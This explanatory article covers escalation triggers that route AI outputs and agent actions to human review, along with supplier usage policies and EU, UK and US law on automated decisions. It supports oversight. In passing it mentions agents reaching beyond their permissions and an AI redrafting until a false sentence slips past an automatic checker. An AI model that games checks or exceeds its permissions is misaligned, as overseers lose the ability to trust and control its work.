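# Deciding in advance which AI outputs a person must review: escalation triggers by content type and claim category

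## What is an escalation trigger?

An escalation trigger is a rule, fixed in advance, that sends an AI output to a person for review before it takes effect. Organisations write these rules when they give AI a recurring job, such as answering customers, approving refunds, moderating comments or drafting text for publication. The AI saves little work if a person checks every output, but without any checks every mistake reaches a customer or a reader, so triggers determine which outputs a person reviews. The output may be text or an action such as a payment, and the software may be an agent, meaning a system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal.

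Engineers use "escalate" in a strict sense. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a proposed design for controlling agents while they run, defines it as an interruption that routes a decision to a higher authority and suspends the agent until that authority responds. In that design, the higher authority can be another agent with wider permissions, whereas an escalation trigger always sends the decision to a person. An alert alone is not an escalation because it doesn't suspend the agent. Guidance from Amazon Web Services, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts actions into "autonomous", "notify" and "approve". The agent waits only for actions in the "approve" tier, while those in the "notify" tier go ahead as an operator is informed.

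### One statement, from filing to profile

A hypothetical publisher sells company profiles. Its AI reads filings and news and drafts 10,000 statements a month. Of these, 7,000 are routine facts, such as an address or a founding year; 1,500 state a relationship, such as ownership; 800 are forecasts or comparisons; 500 are quotations; and 200 accuse somebody of wrongdoing.

One of the 1,500 relationship statements is "Aldmoor Group owns Tarn Freight" (both companies are invented too). The AI picks Aldmoor's annual report and a year of news as its sources. The annual report lists a 48% stake in Tarn, but a news article calls Aldmoor the owner. The AI drafts the sentence, and a second program labels it "relationship" and estimates that it is 93% likely to be correct. The publishing system then puts it on the page, and clients' databases copy it overnight.

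An editor could have stepped in at four points. They could have approved the list of sources before the AI opened them, answered a question when the 48% and the word "owner" didn't match, or read the finished sentence before it went live. They could also have come across it a month later in a batch of published statements, after the clients already had it.

If nobody intervenes, the sentence becomes a released item, an output that took effect without human review. The label came from the trigger detector, the software or model that checks whether an output falls under a trigger. If it had labelled the sentence a routine fact, a rule about relationships would never have fired. Human classification removes this dependence on the detector because a person decides which category an item belongs to, or whether a claim holds. Here, an editor would decide whether 48% amounts to ownership.

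### Five kinds of trigger

The research and advisory firm Gartner has five escalation triggers, which the Japanese technology publisher ITmedia (2026) described for software teams. The right-hand column of the table applies them to the invented publisher.

| Trigger | What fires it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Category rule | The kind of output, however confident the model is | Every accusation of wrongdoing goes to an editor |
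| Confidence threshold | An estimated chance of being correct below a set value | A founding year rated 70% goes to an editor, because the threshold is 90% |
| Size of consequence | Value, reach or volume above a set limit | A correction that would alter more than 50 profiles waits for approval |
| Attempt to act outside permission | The AI reaches for a system or power that it does not have | The AI tries to email a company for comment |
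| Random sample | Chance alone | An editor reads 2% of statements, whatever they say |

The Aldmoor sentence, at 93% confidence, passes a 90% threshold, but a category rule on ownership would still stop it for review. ITmedia gives customer complaints, regulated advice, legal questions and sensitive business decisions as examples of matters for such rules. Many organisations would add adverse decisions, which deny, reduce or end something for the person concerned. A confidence score measures how likely an output is to be right, not how much harm an error would do or who has the authority to make the decision. A course page from Aalto University's *Human Oversight and Appropriate Automation* distinguishes review, which checks quality, from approval, which preserves authority. A manager may need to sign a dismissal letter even when the draft is flawless.

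Confidence thresholds are reliable only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Of the items that such a model rates 90% likely to be right, 90% are right. If only 75% are right, a 90% threshold lets through far more errors than expected.

Triggers based on size are easier to apply because software can read an amount without judging whether anything is true. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority also asks for approval before irreversible acts such as deleting data, sending communications or making payments in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Reversibility matters for the publisher because it can't correct a sentence in 300 clients' databases as easily as one on its own website.

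An agent's attempt to exceed its permissions is a warning sign, whatever its goal. IMDA gives the example of CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent. A developer may have given standing approval to a command that fetches documentation. If a later command follows the same pattern but also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can require fresh approval. IMDA also says the system should refuse by default when no approval policy covers a new action or the human supervisor can't be reached.

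Those four triggers fire only on features somebody thought to name, whereas a random sample can also find kinds of error nobody expected. However, it provides little coverage where errors are rare but serious. At the invented publisher, a 2% sample would include 200 statements a month, but only about four of the 200 accusations. Organisations should calculate these numbers before adopting any rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running such systems, states that a percentage is not an operating policy without the expected number of cases for human review. A sample drawn after publication doesn't hold anything back, but Gartner counts it as a trigger because it also determines when a person looks.

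### Four places for review

An escalation trigger determines whether a person reviews an AI output. The organisation must also decide where in the workflow to place that person, and Gartner's scheme has four positions.

The agent presents what it intends to do and waits for approval before acting. Each stop takes staff time and delays the work, so ITmedia's account reserves it for cases where a wrong action would do more harm than a late one. The person can approve a whole plan instead of single steps. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, added a "Plan Mode" to its coding agent for this purpose after finding that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated permission requests. *ワークフローに人によるチェックポイントを組み込む*, a guide by the software company GitLab to building human checkpoints into workflows, also puts its most important check at this stage. GitLab argues that by the time code exists,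 it already reflects the main choices about approach and scope. A late reviewer can find mistakes in the execution but will struggle to overturn the plan.

Some problems, though, appear only once the work has begun. The AI could not have noticed the mismatch between "48%" and "owner" until it had opened both documents. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured how common this is in coding and database tasks. They removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each of 300 tasks, and gave the AI a tool for asking a simulated colleague. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, and 11% when it had only the written instructions. Review during the task lets the agent stop, ask about gaps like these and continue with the answer, which usually takes less work than redoing a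 finished task.

Relying on the agent alone to decide when to stop is fragile. The four models in the experiment solved between 86% and 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they were given all the information, but between 5% and 39% when they had to notice the gaps and ask. These models date from early 2026 and newer ones may be better at asking, but the result is a reason to set fixed rules for the middle of a task too, such as "stop whenever two sources disagree about a stake".

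With review before release, the output is held for a person to check before it reaches a customer, a record or the next system. The AI can keep drafting while outputs await review, so throughput suffers less than when a person must approve each step. ITmedia adds the condition that the organisation must be able to hold the output. If the publisher's drafts flow automatically into a search index, they are already public when the editor reviews them.

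Afterwards, people read a share of the completed work to estimate how many errors are getting out and to notice drift, a gradual change in performance as the model, the sources or the subject matter changes. They cannot prevent the errors they find at this stage.

### Two errors, and the trade between them

A trigger list can fail by causing missed escalations or unnecessary ones. A missed escalation is an item that was released when it should have gone to a person. An unnecessary escalation is an item sent to a person even though the AI output was right and no rule or duty required review. For example, if the publisher's lawyers require an editor to read every accusation, escalating an accusation is necessary even if it is correct, and releasing it unread is a missed escalation.

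Reducing missed escalations usually increases unnecessary ones, and vice versa. Suppose that 140 of the publisher's 7,000 routine facts are wrong, and that a threshold of 80% sends 200 facts to editors, 60 of them wrong. That leaves 80 missed escalations and 140 unnecessary ones. If raising the threshold to 95% sends 900 facts, 110 of them wrong, missed escalations fall to 30 and unnecessary ones rise to 790. The higher threshold catches 50 more errors but adds 650 unnecessary reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an error costs compared with a review, which a simple formula can express.

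Human review can be expensive. The Business Times opinion piece *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. Reviewers also tire, so a queue full of correct items can lower the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs sent to a reviewer that the reviewer corrects. For example, an editor who has approved 300 founding years in a row may check the next one less carefully.

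A better detector can improve this trade-off. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, trained a small statistical model that combined several signals of uncertainty to predict when an AI content moderator was wrong. On a test set of about 900 moderation decisions by GPT-4o mini, the best single-signal method sent 331 to people. The combined method sent 148, and the estimated total cost fell from $132 to $38. That total includes the cost of missed errors as well as reviews, so the saving did not come only from fewer reviews. The gains were smaller on a set of videos, and for some models there were none.

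*Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) analyses a rule with two settings: the score an answer must reach from an automatic checker, and the number of attempts the AI gets before the task goes to an expert. Lowering the score or allowing more attempts can raise the share of work that needs no person, but the paper proves that neither guarantees better output. If a publisher lets its AI redraft a sentence until the checker passes it, the final sentence may be true, or it may be false but worded so that the checker misses the error.

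### Why decide before automating?

The simplest reason is volume. An AI that misreads a 48% stake as ownership will repeat in every similar filing a mistake that an editor would make once. If this error affected 4% of the hypothetical publisher's relationship statements, 60 wrong statements would go out each month. By the time of a quarterly audit, 180 would have gone out, and many would already be in clients' systems.

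By then the people who could have caught them may have other jobs. IMDA warns that staff can lose the ability to carry out a process by hand, leaving nobody to take over when the agent fails. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that naming reviewers in an escalation table does not preserve their skill. The guide therefore treats the escalation route as part of the launch. Each flag should identify who is accountable for the decision, what is at stake, the evidence, the available options, why the automation cannot decide, and what will restart the paused work.

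The publisher also loses its basis for comparing the AI's accuracy with its editors'. An AI that gets 2% of statements wrong is better than the editors if they got 3% wrong, but worse if they got 0.5% wrong. The publisher can count the editors' mistakes while they still write the profiles. Once they have stopped, it has to pay people to write profiles again to make the comparison.

If a company doesn't decide in advance when to escalate, the model's default threshold applies, and that threshold varies widely between models. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) told eight models how accurate a prediction was likely to be and asked whether to act on it or escalate. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano, a model from the same family. A company that relies on the default may therefore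 find that its threshold changes when it upgrades the model.

*Uniform governance across AI agents will lead to their failure* (IT-Online, 2026) reports a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that, by 2027, 40% of enterprises will demote or decommission autonomous agents because of governance gaps they found only after incidents. The arguments above do not depend on this forecast.

There is a serious argument against choosing triggers in advance. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, advise developers against writing automated tests for an AI product before building its features. They argue that language models can fail in endless ways, so nobody can anticipate what will break, and effort spent on imagined errors is wasted. They recommend writing checks for the errors developers discover instead. They are writing about software testing, but the argument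 also applies to escalation triggers. IMDA's framework includes an example. Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built an agent to fill in security questionnaires and found early in development that it was prone to errors when it drew on expired versions of documents. A list of sensitive topics written in advance would probably have missed this problem.

Husain and Shankar allow an exception for constraints that a team already knows, which covers a good part of any trigger list. A publisher, for example, knows before any error occurs that publishing accusations risks libel. A late test delays a developer, but a late trigger may come after an accusation has already been published. The objection is much stronger against setting an exact confidence threshold or finely dividing routine facts into safe and unsafe ones, because those choices are guesses until the team has seen errors.

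A gradual launch lets an organisation start with the rules it knows it needs and work out the rest from experience. Singapore's Government Technology Agency, another of IMDA's cases, first gave coding agents only to its own employees, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It widened access after this phase revealed problems, including too many approval requests. The invented publisher could hold all 10,000 statements for review during the first month, while its editors are still available, and set its thresholds based on the mistakes they find.

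## Which decisions do AI companies and the law reserve for a person?

Some of an organisation's triggers come from its AI supplier or the law. The hypothetical publisher can wait for its editors to find mistakes before it sets a threshold for founding years. But a company that builds on Claude or GPT agrees to the supplier's usage policy, which lists decisions a person must review from the first day. Statutes add others. Most of these are category rules, based on the subject of a decision and its effect on somebody.

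### Anthropic's eleven areas

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version that took effect on 12 November 2026, sets conditions for what the company calls "High-risk AI Recommendations". They fall into eleven areas:

- Legal advice: telling someone their rights or what to do in a specific matter, or preparing documents for them to sign or file.
- Medical advice: diagnosing, interpreting an individual's symptoms or test results, or changing a treatment or dose. Mental health counts.
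- Financial advice: a personal recommendation on specific investments, or advice on someone's own taxes.
- Credit: approving, refusing or setting the terms of a loan, or producing a credit score for that purpose.
- Insurance: pricing or cancelling a policy, or deciding a claim.
- Housing: deciding or ranking applications, ending a tenancy, starting an eviction.
- Employment: screening, hiring, pay, shifts, appraisal and discipline.
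- Education and credentials: admissions, findings of misconduct, professional licences, and the marking of exams that determine any of these or graduation (multiple-choice tests are exempt).
- Access to healthcare: triage, waiting lists and eligibility for treatment.
- Public benefits and essential services: who gets them and how much.
- Legal status and adjudication: the outcome of civil or administrative cases, immigration, asylum and citizenship.

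In each area a qualified person must "meaningfully review" the recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer needs the authority to change it, the training or experience to evaluate it, and a licence if the law requires one for the underlying work. They stay responsible for its accuracy. The organisation must also tell the individual concerned that it used AI, though it doesn't have to name the model.

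Anthropic does not define "meaningfully". Suppose an employer asks Claude to rank 1,000 applicants and then interviews the top 30. No one explicitly rejected the other 970, but screening and ranking are both on the list. A recruiter who reads only the top 30 applications has probably not reviewed the rankings that kept the other applicants from an interview. A trigger has to cover the ranking itself, for instance by sending the recruiter every candidate just below the cutoff and a sample from the lower ranks.

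Organisations don't need a reviewer for general information, such as how a mortgage works, or for help in understanding a decision that a qualified person has already given. They also don't need one for internal drafting, research and summaries, as long as these aren't the final recommendation. Nor do they need one to carry out a decision that a person has made, or to apply a fixed formula that requires no judgement by the model about the individual. The requirement also doesn't cover business operations that neither advise nor decide about a specific individual.

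The drafting exclusion is the easiest to stretch. An insurer might have Claude summarise each claim file for an adjuster who then decides. If the summary leaves out a doctor's letter, that omission can determine the adjuster's decision even if the summary recommends nothing, and the adjuster's signature won't reveal it. An organisation that relies on this exclusion should at least have its staff open the underlying file when the decision goes against the claimant.

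Anthropic waives review for four kinds of decision if the outcome is "wholly favorable" to the individual and the law permits it: paying an insurance claim, approving coverage for care that a clinician has ordered, granting eligibility for a healthcare service, and granting or continuing a public benefit. A partial approval, a reduced amount or an approval with conditions doesn't qualify.

Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude to make or suggest decisions about whom to investigate, arrest, charge, sentence or release, even if a person reviews the output. Nobody could usefully approve each movement of a robot arm in advance. For robots, vehicles and medical devices that act on Claude's output without human approval, Anthropic instead asks for a qualified person who can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also enforce its own limits on things like speed, force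 or dose.

None of the publisher's 10,000 invented statements clearly falls within the eleven areas, because company profiles contain neither advice to individuals nor decisions about them. Anthropic's list therefore wouldn't require the publisher's editors to review any of the statements, including the 200 accusations of wrongdoing. Anthropic also prohibits misleading information about a person or organisation, but that rule doesn't specify when a person should check the output.

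### How OpenAI and Google draw the line

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), effective from 20 November, prohibit the "automation of high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has a narrower rule on automated decisions that harm someone's rights.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of version | Effective 12 November 2026 | Effective 20 November 2026 | Last modified 17 December 2024 |
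| What needs a person | Recommendations in eleven defined areas | Steps that materially affect a person's rights, safety or other important interests | Automated decisions with a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" |
| Areas | Closed list | Twelve examples, including critical infrastructure and migration | Seven examples, including employment and social welfare |
| What the person does | Reviews, with authority to change | Reviews | Supervises |
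| Who may do it | Someone with relevant training or experience, licensed if the law requires it | Not defined, except that licensed advice needs a licensed professional | Not defined |
| Favourable decisions | Review waived for four kinds | No waiver | Outside the rule unless they cause harm |

If a lender's AI refuses a loan application and nobody reviews the decision, the lender has a problem under all three policies. If the AI approves an £8,000 loan without review, the lender breaks Anthropic's rule, because the waiver for favourable decisions does not cover credit. OpenAI's rule probably applies too, since a debt of that size materially affects the borrower. Google's rule would apply only if the loan damaged the borrower's rights. A company that switches between suppliers, or sends each task to whichever model is cheapest, needs triggers that satisfy the strictest supplier's policy.

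OpenAI's list is open-ended ("areas such as"), so a customer can't assume a use is permitted just because it isn't listed. Anthropic's definitions are much longer but more definite, so an insurer can look up "prior authorization" and find it.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from October of that year, restricted the automation of "high-stakes decisions". The new text adds the word "actions", along with transactions, submissions and "other steps". OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes this as a clarification, but it matters for agents. An agent that files a tenant's reply to an eviction notice has not decided anything about the tenant, but if it files the wrong form, the tenant may lose the home. A trigger list that covers only decisions would miss that submission.

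All three companies can also make exceptions. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers, OpenAI grants exceptions to specific partners case by case, and Google allows them where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm. National security and law enforcement uses now require OpenAI's approval. In its principles for such partnerships, OpenAI rules out support for high-stakes decisions, including the use of force, without "appropriate human judgment and accountability".

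### What Anthropic added and dropped

The current lists are recent, and not every change to them has been an addition. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned automated decisions about credit, jobs and housing outright. Only businesses that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice had to have a qualified professional review the content.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) replaced those bans with conditional permission. A lender could now use Claude in loan decisions if a professional in the field reviewed them. Anthropic explained the new category in *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024), saying that some decisions have significant consequences for individuals and require specialised expertise. The policy listed seven areas. Six were the familiar ones, such as law, healthcare and employment. The seventh was journalism, which Anthropic defined as using its products to generate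 content automatically and publish it "for external consumption".

The publisher's whole output would have fallen under that description, but it is less clear whether an editor had to read it all. The review clause required human review of "advice, recommendations, or subjective decisions" that directly affect individuals. Anthropic strongly encouraged review of other content but didn't require it. The clause surely didn't cover a founding year, though it might have covered an accusation against a named director.

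In August 2025 Anthropic limited the requirements to consumer-facing outputs, excluding dealings between businesses, and cited the growing use of Claude inside companies (*Usage policy update*, 2025). Journalism stayed on the list that took effect that September, according to Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026) and Punto Informatico's *Anthropic non permette di sviluppare armi con Claude*. But a publisher that sold its profiles only to banks could reasonably have concluded that the rule no longer applied to it.

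The November 2026 text drops journalism and replaces the seven broad areas with the eleven detailed ones. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, and gives health and finance as examples of the high-risk uses Anthropic wanted to clarify. Anthropic may have dropped journalism because the requirements' stated aim is now to protect individuals who receive advice or are the subject of a decision, and news articles seldom involve either. Other sections of the policy cover deceptive publishing, including a new ban on networks of sites that pose as independent sources to influence search engines and AI answers.

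The same focus on individuals seems to have replaced the consumer-facing test. Under the 2025 announcement, a software firm that sells a candidate-ranking tool to employers could argue that the rules did not apply because its customers were businesses. That argument looks weak under the 2026 wording, because the tool ranks people for jobs regardless of who bought it.

Anthropic also changed who may do the review. The earlier clause, preserved in ConductAtlas' *High-Risk Use Case Operator Safeguard Requirements*, an entry in an independent tracker of company terms, required "a qualified professional in that field". The new clause allows anyone with suitable training or experience, unless the law requires a licence. It is stricter about the review itself, which must be meaningful and able to change the result.

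A supplier's list is a poor sole reason for a trigger. If the publisher had sent accusations to an editor only because Anthropic listed journalism, its justification would have disappeared on 12 November, even though the risk of libel had not changed. The organisation should write its own reason next to each trigger and add the supplier's rule as a second reason where it applies.

### European and British law

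The EU's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Regulation's own example is the refusal of an online credit application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

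A company can have a person review each case before the decision, which takes the decision outside Article 22, or it can rely on an exception and have a person review the decision afterwards if someone objects. The second route requires far less review, because most people don't object, but mistakes go uncorrected when the people affected never learn that they can.

The guidelines of the EU's data protection authorities require oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. They exclude "a token gesture", so a signature alone does not make a decision human. Anthropic's "qualified person" closely resembles the reviewer they describe.

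Article 22 of the GDPR is broader than Anthropic's usage policy in one respect, because it concerns automated processing of any kind, while the policy exempts fixed formulas in which the model exercises no judgement. A benefits office that cuts payments with a spreadsheet rule may well need a reviewer under the GDPR, even though the usage policy doesn't require one.

The EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to scores in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when it accepts or refuses a customer. Article 22 mostly doesn't cover profiles of companies, but if the publisher sold banks a "payment reliability" score for sole traders and the banks largely followed it, the publisher could be responsible for a decision it thought its clients were making.

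Britain has loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22, with the new rules taking effect in February 2026. Organisations may now make significant decisions by automated means on most lawful grounds if they tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. They may not rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a ground that the Act created for purposes such as preventing crime and responding to emergencies. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". A British lender will therefore less often need a person to review a refusal before it is issued, but must have someone available to intervene if the applicant asks.

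The European Commission proposed a smaller relaxation in November 2025 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to EU digital law. The proposal would clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is mainly a rule about design. It requires providers of high-risk systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, resist the tendency to over-trust it, override its output and stop it. The article sets a strict rule about individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. In other uses, such as a bank's credit model, well-trained overseers could satisfy the article by watching the system and intervening when something looks wrong,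 without reading every refusal.

The Act's annex of high-risk uses overlaps heavily with the companies' lists. It includes education, employment, credit scoring, life and health insurance, public benefits, migration and justice. The Act also has exclusions similar to Anthropic's, for narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work, but they do not apply if the system profiles individuals.

Article 14 of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus moves that date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the annex, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on those dates in May 2026. On that timetable, an employer has no duty under Article 14 in December 2026, but Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to it in full. A company that postpones its review triggers because the AI Act has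 been delayed may therefore be breaking the GDPR.

The delay does not cover Article 50(4), which has applied since August 2026 and matters far more to the publisher. It requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. It does not require them to review the text, but they can omit the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

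If an editor reads only the one accusation in a profile of forty statements, the profile probably doesn't count as human-reviewed, since the exemption concerns the published text and the other 39 statements went out unread. The publisher could have an editor read every profile that touches on public affairs, or it could label the profiles and have its editors concentrate on the statements most likely to do damage. Labeling is cheaper, but it doesn't protect a company that a profile wrongly accuses.

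The Digital Services Act lets an online platform remove a post automatically, but if the user complains, Article 20(6) requires the platform to decide the complaint under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. Someone who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. Micro and small enterprises are generally exempt from these rules on complaints.

### American rules on denials

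The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its clearest rules concern health insurance, and they protect patients against denials.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits AI and other software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another health professional competent in the clinical issue may make those decisions. Insurers may still let software approve care, such as a scan. The software must also use the patient's own medical history, not just data about groups.

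Other states have similar laws but limit the software's role differently. Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Nebraska says only that AI may not be the sole basis for one, which gives a physician more room to rely on a model's recommendation. Arizona has required a medical director to review denials individually since July 2026. An insurer that operates in all four states would need to keep its AI from making any part of a denial decision and let a clinician decide independently.

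These state laws don't cover every health plan. Many large American employers pay for their staff's healthcare themselves, and federal law largely shields such plans from state insurance rules. Medicare Advantage plans, the private alternative to the government's insurance for older people, follow federal regulations, which already require a physician or other suitable professional to review a denial on medical grounds before the plan issues it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a statute.

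The legislators had a reason to specify who must decide. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account, but if it is accurate, a rule requiring only "human review" would have changed nothing, because a doctor had already signed off on every denial.

The main document for federal agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to test such systems before use, assess their impact, train the operators, provide human oversight and offer affected people a timely human review or appeal where appropriate. An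 agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver.

The phrase "principal basis" leaves agencies some discretion. A benefits office might avoid the label by describing a fraud score as one of six factors. Whether that description is accurate depends on how caseworkers use the score. If they cut off benefits for 97% of the people it flags, the other five factors have little effect on their decisions.

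### Should a person check approvals too?

Anthropic's waiver, Google's policy and the American insurance laws all treat adverse decisions more strictly than favourable ones. The main argument for this is that wrong refusals and wrong approvals harm different parties. A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses a scan may go untreated, and often lacks the time or knowledge to appeal. If the insurer wrongly pays for the scan, it loses money that it can track in its accounts, and it was the insurer, not the patient, that chose to use the AI.

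Cost also favours reviewing only denials when approvals are numerous and small. Suppose a hypothetical insurer's AI approves 9,000 claims a month and denies 1,000, and each review costs £20. Checking the denials costs £20,000 a month, and checking the approvals as well would add £180,000. If 1% of the approvals are wrong and the average claim is £900, the insurer loses £81,000 a month, so reviewing approvals would cost more than the errors even if reviewers caught them all. If the average claim is £5,000, the loss rises to £450,000, and review pays for itself if reviewers catch more than 40% of the errors.

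So the case for letting approvals through without review depends on their size, and for public money the sums can be very large. The US Government Accountability Office put federal agencies' improper payments at about $162 billion in the 2024 fiscal year, of which roughly 84% were overpayments. Most of these payments had nothing to do with AI, but they show that errors in people's favour can drain money from a programme that other people depend on.

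A wrong approval can also harm the person who receives it. In Britain, many unpaid carers built up debts of thousands of pounds because the Department for Work and Pensions kept paying them Carer's Allowance after their earnings had passed the limit, even though it often held tax data that could have alerted it. "Continuing a public benefit" is one of the decisions for which Anthropic waives review, and each of these payments would have looked wholly favourable on the day it was made.

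Waiving review for only these four decisions is still better than a general rule that approvals are safe. Anthropic's waiver does not cover loans, which can ruin a borrower who can't afford them, or hiring, housing or university admission, where accepting one applicant usually means refusing another. Professional licences need review whether they are granted or refused, since a wrongly licensed surgeon is dangerous mainly to other people. For medical coverage, the waiver applies only to care that a clinician has already ordered, so a person has judged the treatment even if nobody reviews the coverage approval.

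A harder problem is that the error rate among approvals may rise above 1%. Once people discover that an insurer pays claims under £900 without review, some will submit false claims for £890. Claimants have no similar reason to seek a false denial, though the insurer may profit from one. Staff who review only denials won't notice if the error rate among approvals triples.

Differences in speed can also be unfair. Suppose a benefits office receives equal numbers of applications from two districts. It automatically approves 90% from one and 60% from the other, and sends the rest to a caseworker with a three-week backlog. Even if every final decision were correct, four times as many people would be waiting in the second district, and some of them would miss rent payments.

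The best approach for most organisations is to review both kinds of decision, with different triggers. A person reviews every denial, reduction and termination before it takes effect. Approvals go through without review unless they exceed a set value or fall in a random sample, which catches some of the errors below that value. In the invented insurer's case, reviewing a 2% sample of approvals would cost £3,600 a month and cover about two of the 90 errors. That is too few to recover much money, but over a year the sample would reveal a large increase in errors. Where an approval creates a debt, uses up a scarce place or exposes a third party to danger, the organisation should treat it like a denial.

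Delays need their own trigger, because a system that can't deny a claim without a human may leave difficult claims pending instead. This is presumably why California's law covers delays and modifications as well as denials. A rule such as "send any claim without a decision after five days to an adjuster" ensures that a person sees these claims.

### Who enforces these rules?

AI suppliers enforce their policies mainly by restricting access. Until November 2026, Anthropic reserved the right to act if it learned of a violation. Rijo points out that the new text lets it act if it suspects one. The new text also adds warnings and limits to the existing penalties of throttling, suspension and termination. OpenAI may also withdraw access, and customers can appeal.

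It's hard to see how either company would detect a missing reviewer. A supplier may notice that a customer is asking its model to rank job applicants, but it can't see whether a recruiter then read the ranking, because that happens in the customer's own systems. Neither policy asks customers to submit evidence of this review. OpenAI had more of a checkpoint until November 2022, when it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and switched to a mixture of automated and manual monitoring. In *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), the law firm Marks & Clerk doubts whether contractual terms are a sufficient remedy and asks whether Anthropic will act against businesses that fail to control their own users.

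The policies may have more force between businesses. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, warns product teams that a client or their own legal department can now cite the policy's explicit wording against them. A bank considering a credit tool built on Claude could refuse to sign a contract until the supplier shows who reviews rejected applications.

Statutes have led to cases, but few have depended on the quality of a human review. In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million for several breaches in how it managed riders by algorithm, including the lack of a proper way to obtain human intervention. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers whom its software had linked to fraud. Uber argued that its staff had been involved, but the court treated the decisions as automated because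 Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic.

Families in the United States have sued UnitedHealth, alleging that the insurer used an algorithm in place of doctors to cut off care after hospital stays. UnitedHealth denies this. A federal judge dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 but let those for breach of contract continue, because the insurance documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

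For anyone who writes a trigger list, the Uber ruling means that when a driver or a regulator challenges a decision, the organisation has to prove that a person took part. An entry reading "approved by J. Smith" is weak evidence of that. A useful record contains what the reviewer saw, how long they had, whether they could change the result, and how often they did.

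## Which kinds of claim should a person check before publication?

AI suppliers' policies and most laws on automated decisions protect people whose loan, job or benefit is at stake, but rarely people an AI only describes. A publisher, an advertiser or a company with a customer chatbot therefore has to decide for itself which statements a person must check before publication. Brokers, drug companies, newsrooms and Wikipedia faced this choice long before AI could write, and their rules single out much the same claims: accusations, health and legal statements, promises about money, comparisons, quotations and claims about cause and effect.

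### Where AI gets the news wrong

The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, produced one of the largest studies of AI errors in news, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and journalists rated 2,709 of the answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of those answers. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of answers, while 20% had significant accuracy problems.

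The rate of significant problems depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found them in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, but in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The rate could also be high when the answer was a plain number, such as the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake (47%). The Finnish broadcaster Yle noticed that assistants often combined articles from different dates when a story was still developing.

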